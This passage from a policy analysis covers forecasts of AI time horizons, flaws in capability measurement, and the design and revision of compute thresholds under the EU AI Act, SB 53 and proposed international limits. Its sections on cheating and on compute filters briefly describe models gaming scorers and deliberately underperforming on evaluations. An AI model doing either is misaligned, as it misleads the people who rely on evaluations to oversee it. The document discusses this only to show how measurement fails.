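Data from inside OpenAI give a much later date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents completed the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a logistic curve through the middle of the two ranges, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months. At this rate it reaches 160 hours around May 2029, almost two years after the central date in the METR example.

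Most of the difference comes from the starting level. Even with METR's 131-day doubling time, the OpenAI series would not reach 160 hours until about January 2029. This estimate is rough because it is based on two ranges of task length and both October figures are below 50%. It also depends on the mix of work, because the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for inference and serving.

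In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data like these that benchmarks with clear right answers badly overstate what AI can do at work. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He makes the same complaint about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks events are several months ahead of that scenario. Both could be right, because Naam looks at the length of tasks that agents finish and Mowshowitz looks at how fast new models improve.

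METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, points to a similar gap. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

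Automatically scored tasks may be a reasonable proxy for the NSA's cyber benchmark, because a break-in either works or fails. They are a worse proxy for "high impact capabilities" in general.

### How earlier forecasts did

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* extended the trend of the previous six years and projected that AI would complete month-long projects by the end of the decade. The central date in the worked example is June 2027, two and a half years before the decade ends.

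Other forecasts have already proved too slow. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, first estimated a doubling time of 8 months for cyber capability and later cut it to 4.7 months. This shortened the expected time for a tenfold increase from 27 months to 16. Two newer models then exceeded both trends. Panels run by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best 80% horizon to be about 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but a model reached 3.1 hours in May. At any of the three doubling times above, the remaining gap would close in under a month, so the panels' forecast was probably about half a year late.

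These errors are all in the same direction, which is a reason to give recent slopes more weight than the average since 2019, but not to use only the fastest one. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of compute and could no longer be scaled up so quickly. METR's November update shows exponential growth, so it doesn't yet support that prediction, but the prediction also covers 2027.

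A forecast can also look wrong because the measurement is imprecise. The 131-day trend, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, predicted a horizon of 7.8 hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks later. The measured horizon was 12 hours, about 50% higher, but its confidence interval extends down to 5 hours, so we can't conclude from this result that growth had sped up.

### How capability measurements fail

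#### Running out of hard tasks

Estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks that it fails as well as tasks it completes. Without enough failures, the data barely constrain the upper end of the curve. METR warns that its older task suite is unreliable above 16 hours. That suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them. A 12-hour horizon that doubles every 131 days would reach 16 hours in under two months.

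Statistical choices then matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a modelling mistake that METR corrected in March 2026, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is 0.32 doublings, or six weeks of growth at 131 days per doubling. The earlier doubling times predate the correction, so they are probably slightly too short.

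Other tests have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of its 37 benchmarks, and the fitted curve no longer fit the data well. Even a rough estimate required adding ten made-up benchmarks with longer tasks.

Harder tests solve this but change the measure. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which alone makes the projected 160-hour crossing four months earlier. A forecaster who adds scores from a new suite to an old series could mistake the change of tests for a jump in capability. It is safer to retest several older models on the new suite and fit the trend to those scores.

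#### Scaffolds and cheating

A model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its attempts. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with METR's old evaluation software and 164 with the new one, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR found only small differences overall, and random variation could explain much of Sonnet 4.5's increase. Still, an increase from 122 to 164 minutes equals 56 days of growth at 131 days per doubling. A forecasting question should specify either the scaffold or that the best published result counts.

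Models can also get a task marked as solved by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, and human reviewers decide how to score them. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of its attempts at tasks of some length, but one success in six involves cheating. Counting the cheating runs as failures lowers the success rate to 50%. On the curve with k = 0.6, this shortens the horizon by 0.68 doublings and delays the crossing by about three months.

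#### Secret criteria

A secret threshold adds uncertainty that better data on models can't remove. Suppose a forecaster believes the NSA's threshold corresponds to a cyber horizon between 8 and 64 hours (an invented range). Going from 8 to 64 hours takes three doublings, which is 14 months at the UK institute's faster rate and 24 months at its slower one.

Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but argues that the kinds of capability and the standard of evidence should be public. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office also argues for open evaluation findings, which help other researchers. Under the order, the NSA director decides when to share results. Until more is public, a forecaster can ask about something observable, such as whether a developer will announce that it gave the government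 early access. The answer depends partly on whether the developer chooses to publicize its participation.

#### Gains after training

A model can become more capable after release without further training. Besides longer reasoning and repeated attempts, Ansari points to tools and memory, which can turn a modest model into a powerful agent. Ansari also gives a hypothetical case in which extra inference replaces 99% of the training compute.

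METR's data suggest a limit to what repetition alone can do. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50%. With unlimited attempts and a perfect way of recognising the right answer, it would solve all of the mixed tasks, but its overall rate would rise only to 67%. On the example curve, that increase is equivalent to 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress. Better tools might also let it solve some of the tasks it always failed, so a test result applies only to the tools and number of attempts that the evaluators used.

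### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

Developers also set their own capability thresholds, and it can be hard to tell when one has been crossed. One of Anthropic's, for example, is crossed when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its AI development by then.

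Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached the threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast in October as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

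If an estimate is centred on the threshold, a crossing is about as likely as not, even if the range is narrow. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who reads the findings as showing that the company has already crossed the threshold. He also reports that adding recent internal models raises one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. A forecaster with access only to public models would therefore tend to date such a crossing too late.

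### Warning time

A developer knows before training starts that a model will cross a compute threshold, but can't test whether it crosses a capability threshold until there is a model. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks. In the earlier example of a training run in 2027, the company allocated its chips on 1 February, finished the main run on 29 June and released the model on 1 September. Suppose testing takes two weeks and trusted partners get the model on 15 August.

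| Who learns of the crossing | Compute trigger | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 February, seven months before release | 13 July, seven weeks before release |
| Government | By 15 February, under the EU rule | From 16 July at the earliest, if the developer volunteers for the full 30 days |
| Public | Rough limits from data centres, up to two years ahead | Trend forecasts, with ranges of a year or more |

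A developer can estimate sooner whether a model will cross a capability threshold by testing partly trained versions or extrapolating from smaller models. Neither method is reliable if an ability appears late in training or depends on new tools. Tech Policy Press argues that a developer should be able to predict before a run ends whether the government will review its model. Developers can easily do this with a published compute threshold, but not with a secret capability threshold.

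The longer warning exists only for models that cross the compute threshold. If a breakthrough lets a developer reach a dangerous capability with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the EU's presumption doesn't apply, and testing may provide the first warning. The jump-diffusion model can estimate the probability of this happening within a year, but it can't predict which training run will reach the capability.

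## Designing thresholds that hold up under growth and jumps

A compute threshold fails if efficient but dangerous models stay below it, or if growth pushes harmless ones over it. How often either happens depends on how closely compute tracks danger and on how the rule changes over time.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler defend using compute only as a first filter, to decide whose models a regulator should examine. Capability tests come closer to measuring harm, but nobody can test a model before it exists, it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. Compute has none of these problems. A cloud company can also confirm how much compute a developer used without seeing the model's design, and a developer that cuts compute to avoid a rule usually gets a weaker model. Because compute tracks cost, a compute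 threshold mostly exempts small companies. Heim and Koessler would then use capability tests to decide which safety measures a developer has to keep.

Hooker (2024) concludes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that fixed compute thresholds are likely to fail. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can show that 10^25 or 10^26 is the right number, and no law using either has justified its choice. Known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of training data, already occur in much smaller models. Small models also increasingly beat large ones on a public leaderboard, where Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B.

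The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters rather than training compute. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters as Meta's model, but it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Meta's model took 7.2 × 10^23, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Meta's model still ranked higher, which supports Hooker's point that ranking models by compute can give the wrong order.

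Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper neglects the use of thresholds as a first filter and misdescribes existing laws. But both sides would keep thresholds, though Hooker would adjust them automatically and combine several measures in a risk index. The practical question is how long a fixed number can work as a first filter.

Later work has mostly strengthened the objection that training thresholds ignore inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that adding inference to the legal count would make a model's status depend on how each customer uses it. The paper tentatively suggests keeping the 10^26 training threshold and adding a second, lower one instead. Extra inference only helps up to a point, though, since a model of GPT-4's generation probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times as much.

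Ansari summarises four ways to get frontier abilities from a model below the compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra inference. Only the last requires no additional training. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Ansari concludes that thresholds are necessary but not sufficient.

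Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. This made sense before reinforcement learning took a large share of training compute, but a pre-training count now misses that share. The EU's cumulative count includes compute from both stages.

The strongest recent defence of thresholds comes from *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which separates process rules, such as registering a model, from substantive rules, such as a ban on certain uses. A crude proxy is acceptable for registration because an error mainly causes unnecessary paperwork. Suppose that missing a dangerous model costs society $50 million. Registration that costs $100,000 per model is then worthwhile if at least one in 500 covered models is dangerous, but a duty that costs $10 million per model is worthwhile only if at least one in five is. A single threshold can therefore be too high for registration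 and too low for expensive safety measures.

### Seven designs and two tests

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule. The designs below differ in the quantity the rule measures, the value that triggers more scrutiny, or who can change that value.

To compare them, we can use the invented industry from the section on model counts. It releases 40 models a year: five within one OOM of the largest run, eight between one and two OOM below it, and twelve between two and three. We assume the other fifteen are spread evenly over the next two OOM. The largest run in year 0 is 10^27 FLOP and the legal threshold is 10^26, so the rule covers five models. Lawmakers chose that threshold because 10^26 FLOP is just enough to train a dangerous model with the methods of year 0.

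In the growth test, the compute used in every run grows 5x a year for five years, and methods stay the same. The largest run reaches 3.1 × 10^30 FLOP. That may be physically unrealistic, but it tests every design under the same conditions. In the jump test, a new method makes all developers' training ten times as efficient in year 0. Training a dangerous model then takes only 10^25 FLOP, so the eight models in the second group become dangerous too.

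| Design | New models covered in year 5 of the growth test | Dangerous models missed just after the jump | How long the gap lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 | 36 | 8 a year | Until lawmakers lower the line |
| Raised 5x a year | 5 | 8 a year | Widens with every increase |
| One OOM below the largest run | 5 | 8 a year | Widens as the frontier grows |
| Lowered to match efficiency | 36 | 8 a year | Until the regulator measures the gain |
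| Filter at 10^25, then testing | 40 tested | None, if the tests work | No gap |
| 10^26 plus a revenue test | 36 or fewer | At least 8 a year | Until the line changes |
| Designation by an authority | The authority decides | 8 a year at first | Until each decision |

Whether a rule wrongly includes a model depends on what makes models dangerous. Kumar and Manning (2025) point out in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the choice of threshold design depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier. A model that can help someone make a weapon may stay dangerous however far the frontier moves, while one that finds software flaws may become less dangerous once defenders have better models.

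#### A fixed number

In the growth test, the fixed threshold covers 5, 11, 18, 26, 31 and 36 new models in successive years. If a model's danger depends on its absolute compute, the threshold is right to cover all of them. If only models near the frontier are dangerous, it wrongly includes 31 of the 36 in year 5, and would keep including models like them until someone raised it. Kumar and Manning write that policymakers could either narrow the rule, or enlarge the regulator and set lighter duties for less risky models.

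After the efficiency jump, the fixed threshold misses developers one to two orders of magnitude behind the leader. A developer just above 10^25 FLOP crosses 10^26 after 17 months of growth, but smaller developers grow into the range it leaves. A year after the jump, the threshold is missing new models at a rate of about 11 per year.

Existing models already fall into the equivalent gap in Europe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as near the frontier and puts their training compute at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold or less.

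#### A number raised on a schedule

A threshold that rises 5x a year keeps covering five models if training compute grows at the same rate, and developers know its level years ahead. But lawmakers have to guess the growth rate correctly. If compute grows only 2.5x a year, the threshold gains 0.30 OOM a year on the largest training run and passes it after 3.3 years. The rule then covers no models. If lawmakers instead choose 2.5x and compute grows 5x, the rule covers 19 models in year 5.

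A schedule also widens the efficiency gap. One year after the jump, the threshold is at 5 × 10^26, while 10^25 is enough to train a dangerous model. The rule then misses about 16 new models a year, six of which it would have missed without the jump.

#### A frontier-connected line

In Kumar and Manning's version, the regulator identifies the largest model at the start of each quarter and covers any new model no more than one OOM below it. Training compute that grows 5x a year rises by 0.17 OOM in a quarter, so in the example the rule covers about six models by the end of the quarter instead of five.

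Real counts are less steady. Kumar and Manning's data show 7, 19, 16 and 11 new models within one OOM of the frontier in the years 2020 to 2023. The count also depends heavily on a single model. Their median estimate for 2024 is 31, about twice their forecast for later years, because they set that year's largest run at GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A very large run has the opposite effect. Suppose one developer trains a model with 10^28 FLOP in year 0, ten times the expected record. The threshold rises from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and no longer covers any other model, although their capabilities haven't changed. At 5x growth a year, the other developers are covered again one by one over the next 17 months. AlphaGo Master would have had this effect in 2017, even though it could only play Go.

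Counting only general-purpose models would solve the AlphaGo problem. Basing the threshold on the third-largest run would help with the other jumps, because a single new record would then only shift the basis to the run that had been second-largest. The regulator would still need confidential data. Using public estimates, it would treat Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP as the record and set the threshold at 5 × 10^25. If the unofficial estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 for a 2026 model is right, the threshold should be 2.6 times higher. Publishing an accurate threshold would also reveal the size of the largest run.

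Hooker's alternative is to set the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year. If the rule covers the top eighth, one huge run hardly changes the threshold, because only the ranking counts. But if developers release 40 extra small models, the top eighth grows from five models to ten and reaches further below the frontier. Developers also can't know a year's distribution until the year is over. Using the previous year's distribution would set the threshold 0.7 orders of magnitude too low and cover 11 models instead of five.

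Neither design responds to the efficiency jump, because the ranking by physical compute stays the same.

#### A number adjusted for efficiency

A regulator could lower the threshold as methods improve, so that it always marks the same capability. But estimates of efficiency growth differ too much to do this by a fixed formula. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, five years of improvement would lower the threshold to about 10^25 FLOP if efficiency grows 1.57x a year, to 7 × 10^23 at 2.7x, and to 10^21 at 10x.

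Heim and Koessler say that nobody can measure a model's effective compute before training, that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it, and that verifying it might expose a developer's methods. They think effective compute currently suits companies' internal use better than regulation. They also think a threshold should fall no faster than efficiency grows, because society may get better at handling models of a given capability.

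After the jump, the regulator misses the eight models until it measures the gain and lowers the threshold to 10^25. But if only the leading developer has the new method, the eight models were trained with older methods and are still harmless. The lower threshold then wrongly covers models like them until their developers adopt the new method.

Compute growth and efficiency gains therefore require moving a fixed threshold in opposite directions. By year 5, the threshold has to rise to 3.1 × 10^29 FLOP to keep covering five models, but fall to 7 × 10^23 FLOP to keep covering the same capability if efficiency improves 2.7x a year. These values differ by a factor of about 450,000.

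Efficiency gains also give regulators some reason to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler note that better methods and cheaper chips let more small developers build capable models, which increases the cost of oversight. But cheaper chips don't make a run of 10^26 operations more dangerous, and a regulator that raises the threshold to limit that cost accepts more risk.

#### A compute filter followed by evaluation

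The fifth design sets the filter one order of magnitude lower, at 10^25, but requires only notification and testing for models above it. Expensive duties depend on the test results. In year 0 the regulator tests 13 models and finds five dangerous. If each test takes two weeks, one team needs 26 weeks to test them all, and the eight harmless models are wrongly included for two weeks each.

Those eight models are already being tested under the rule when the jump comes. The margin of one OOM covers one tenfold gain. It also covers much of the improvement developers can make after training, which Heim and Koessler estimate is equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more compute. They suggest a margin of about this size to allow for future improvements of that kind.

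Ordinary progress also uses up the margin, in 28 months at 2.7x a year. Growth increases the workload too. By year 5 the regulator is testing all 40 models, which takes 80 weeks of work a year. Two teams can manage this as long as each model still takes only two weeks to test. The harder problem is that a model can pass a test it should have failed, because small changes in wording can alter the results or because the developer has trained it to underperform.

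#### Revenue tests and designation

Adding a revenue condition to a compute threshold can only reduce the number of models covered. It protects universities and start-ups in the growth test, but it doesn't cover the models missed after an efficiency jump. It can also delay the rule for a successful newcomer. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that triples every year would take almost three years to pass California's $500 million revenue threshold, although the state's basic duties would apply to it in the meantime. A rule that covered developers with either high compute or high revenue would include a rich company that trained efficiently, but it would also include some companies with harmless models.

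After the jump, an authority that can designate individual models can add the eight models and leave harmless ones alone, without moving the threshold. But it has to find them first, since developers below the threshold don't have to notify anyone. Suppose each decision takes three months and the office can handle two at once. Eight models would take a year, during which developers would release about 11 more. Designation therefore works well for one unusual model but badly for a general improvement in methods. Developers also find designation harder to predict than a threshold.

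### How revision works in practice

The EU combines a fixed compute threshold with testing, designation and a power to revise the threshold. Article 51, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It mentions algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency but gives no formula. Heim and Koessler read the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as referring to a moving frontier, because lawmakers would have named a date if they had meant a fixed one. On that reading the threshold should rise, although algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it.

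Political pressure has mostly been to raise the threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut a model's classification as systemic. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

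In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Work on the criteria for systemic risk, which would make designations more predictable, had lower priority in the note. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to.

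Enforcement then began with the old threshold, and Ansari's September survey still lists 10^25 as the figure in force. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, defended the Act's ability to keep pace and pointed to the advice of its 60-member scientific panel (Arab 48, 2026, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*). The Commission was then reviewing safety information from more than 30 companies.

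Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would remove the presumption of systemic risk from up to 31 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, since only two have central estimates above that level. The Commission could still designate some of them individually.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make those changes. If a jump came in February 2027, just after the first report, the next report would be due in January 2028. A new law based on that report would normally take effect in January 2029, 23 months after the jump.

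The table compares these delays with growth at 5x a year and with the central estimate of 0.23 tenfold efficiency jumps a year. It assumes that a delegated act takes six months to prepare and then goes through the usual three months of scrutiny.

| Process | Time | Growth of the largest run | Chance of at least one tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between checks, if they come every two months | 2 months | 1.3x | 4% |
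| EU delegated act | 9 months | 3.3x | 16% |
| EU debate without a change, July 2025 to September 2026 | 14 months | 6.5x | 24% |
| California, if a jump comes just after a report | 23 months | 22x | 36% |

The first row is close to Heim and Koessler's advice to examine the number at least every couple of months. Checking that often takes little effort, but it doesn't change the law. A developer with a new method could use it in a 100-day run, test the model for two months and release it after a little over five months, before even a fairly quick delegated act took effect. Revision can keep up with steady growth, since a nine-month delay leaves the threshold about half an OOM behind. To handle jumps, the rule needs a margin or a temporary power that takes effect faster.

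### Strict international limits

Some proposals would prohibit training above a compute threshold. Scher and colleagues, from MIRI, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely.

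They set the limits low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They also expect better algorithms and data to make runs at the limit more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. Barnett puts efficiency growth at 3x to 60x a year, so the margin could be short-lived. A run of 10^24 FLOP would match DeepSeek-R1, which used 4 × 10^24, after 15 months at the low rate and after four months at the high one.

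The agreement stops compute from growing, so growth is no longer a reason to raise such a limit. The remaining problem is efficiency. Barnett argues that governments would have to lower the limit once developers could train catastrophically dangerous models below it, and that a radically more efficient approach could make the method obsolete. Both proposals therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, but compliance is difficult to verify, especially if a government runs a secret programme or AI systems can do the research themselves.

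The agreement would allow up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24. After a tenfold efficiency gain, they could match a training run that previously needed 10^24 operations in six months. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but this would be more intrusive.

#### Cost and enforcement

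A ban on training above 10^24 operations would affect far more than the largest companies, because that much compute costs only about $1.4 million at $2 per H100-hour. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, end the United States' lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also say that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower could reasonably reject the same limit.

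Lower limits are also harder to enforce. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into monitoring known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain workable as limits fall, partly because so few companies make advanced chips. Finding hidden chips becomes unworkable first, because satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) but may miss smaller ones.

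A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, a tenth of that size, would take eight years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, but only 29 days to perform 10^24. Existing records wouldn't rule out such a site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company, and has identified the facilities that house 15% of them. A dedicated government effort would find more, since Epoch AI used public information and looked only for large sites.

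*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers limiting how many chips can work together, for example by capping the speed of connections between them. Developers might get around this by splitting a run across time or separate clusters, so the paper recommends such caps only alongside measures that track total compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes a milder approach, treating 10^26 as a trigger for scrutiny and suggesting that only participating countries receive the newest chips. A threshold of 10^26 is much easier to police than one of 10^24, but efficient models can use up to 100 times more compute and still fall below it.

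### What a regulator should ask of a forecast

To plan its staffing, a regulator needs an interval for the number of models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 47 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2027, with a 90% interval from 27 to 81. The evidence so far suggests a count in the lower part of that range or below it, so a sensible plan would start with a small staff and set in advance the count at which the regulator hires a second team. The forecast should also give the expected number of models with undisclosed compute. Otherwise, the regulator could mistake missing disclosures for a slowdown in the industry.

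The forecast should include a jump scenario that names specific models. For the EU threshold, the forecaster would list the models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because a tenfold efficiency gain would make them equivalent to models above the threshold. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Kimi K2.5 are all in this range. The regulator can use the list to decide whom to contact first if a jump happens, and the jump rate to estimate how likely one is before the next revision.

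Finally, the forecast should state what would trigger a review. Reasonable conditions include:

- The count falls outside the 90% interval. Even if the forecast is well calibrated, this will happen in about one yearly review in ten.
- The largest run is more than ten times the previous record. Under a frontier-connected rule, the regulator should check at once which models the new record would release.
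- A model below the line matches models above it on tests chosen in advance. In the earlier Bayesian example, one surprising result put the chance of a real jump at 61% and a second independent one raised it to 91%. The first could prompt a request for information and the second a designation or a lower line.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the automation of AI research. They propose specifying in advance the point at which automation is likely to pose severe risks, and giving companies incentives to move resources away from the most dangerous work after that point. They aren't certain that slowing research would do more good than harm, but argue that it won't be an option without preparation.

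A compute law could prepare in the same way by letting the regulator temporarily extend notification and testing to models up to one order of magnitude below the threshold. The regulator could do this after the second surprising result, for six months, while lawmakers decide on a permanent change. In the example with 40 models a year, this would add about four models. If paperwork costs $100,000 per model, a false alarm would cost developers about $400,000, plus the cost of testing.
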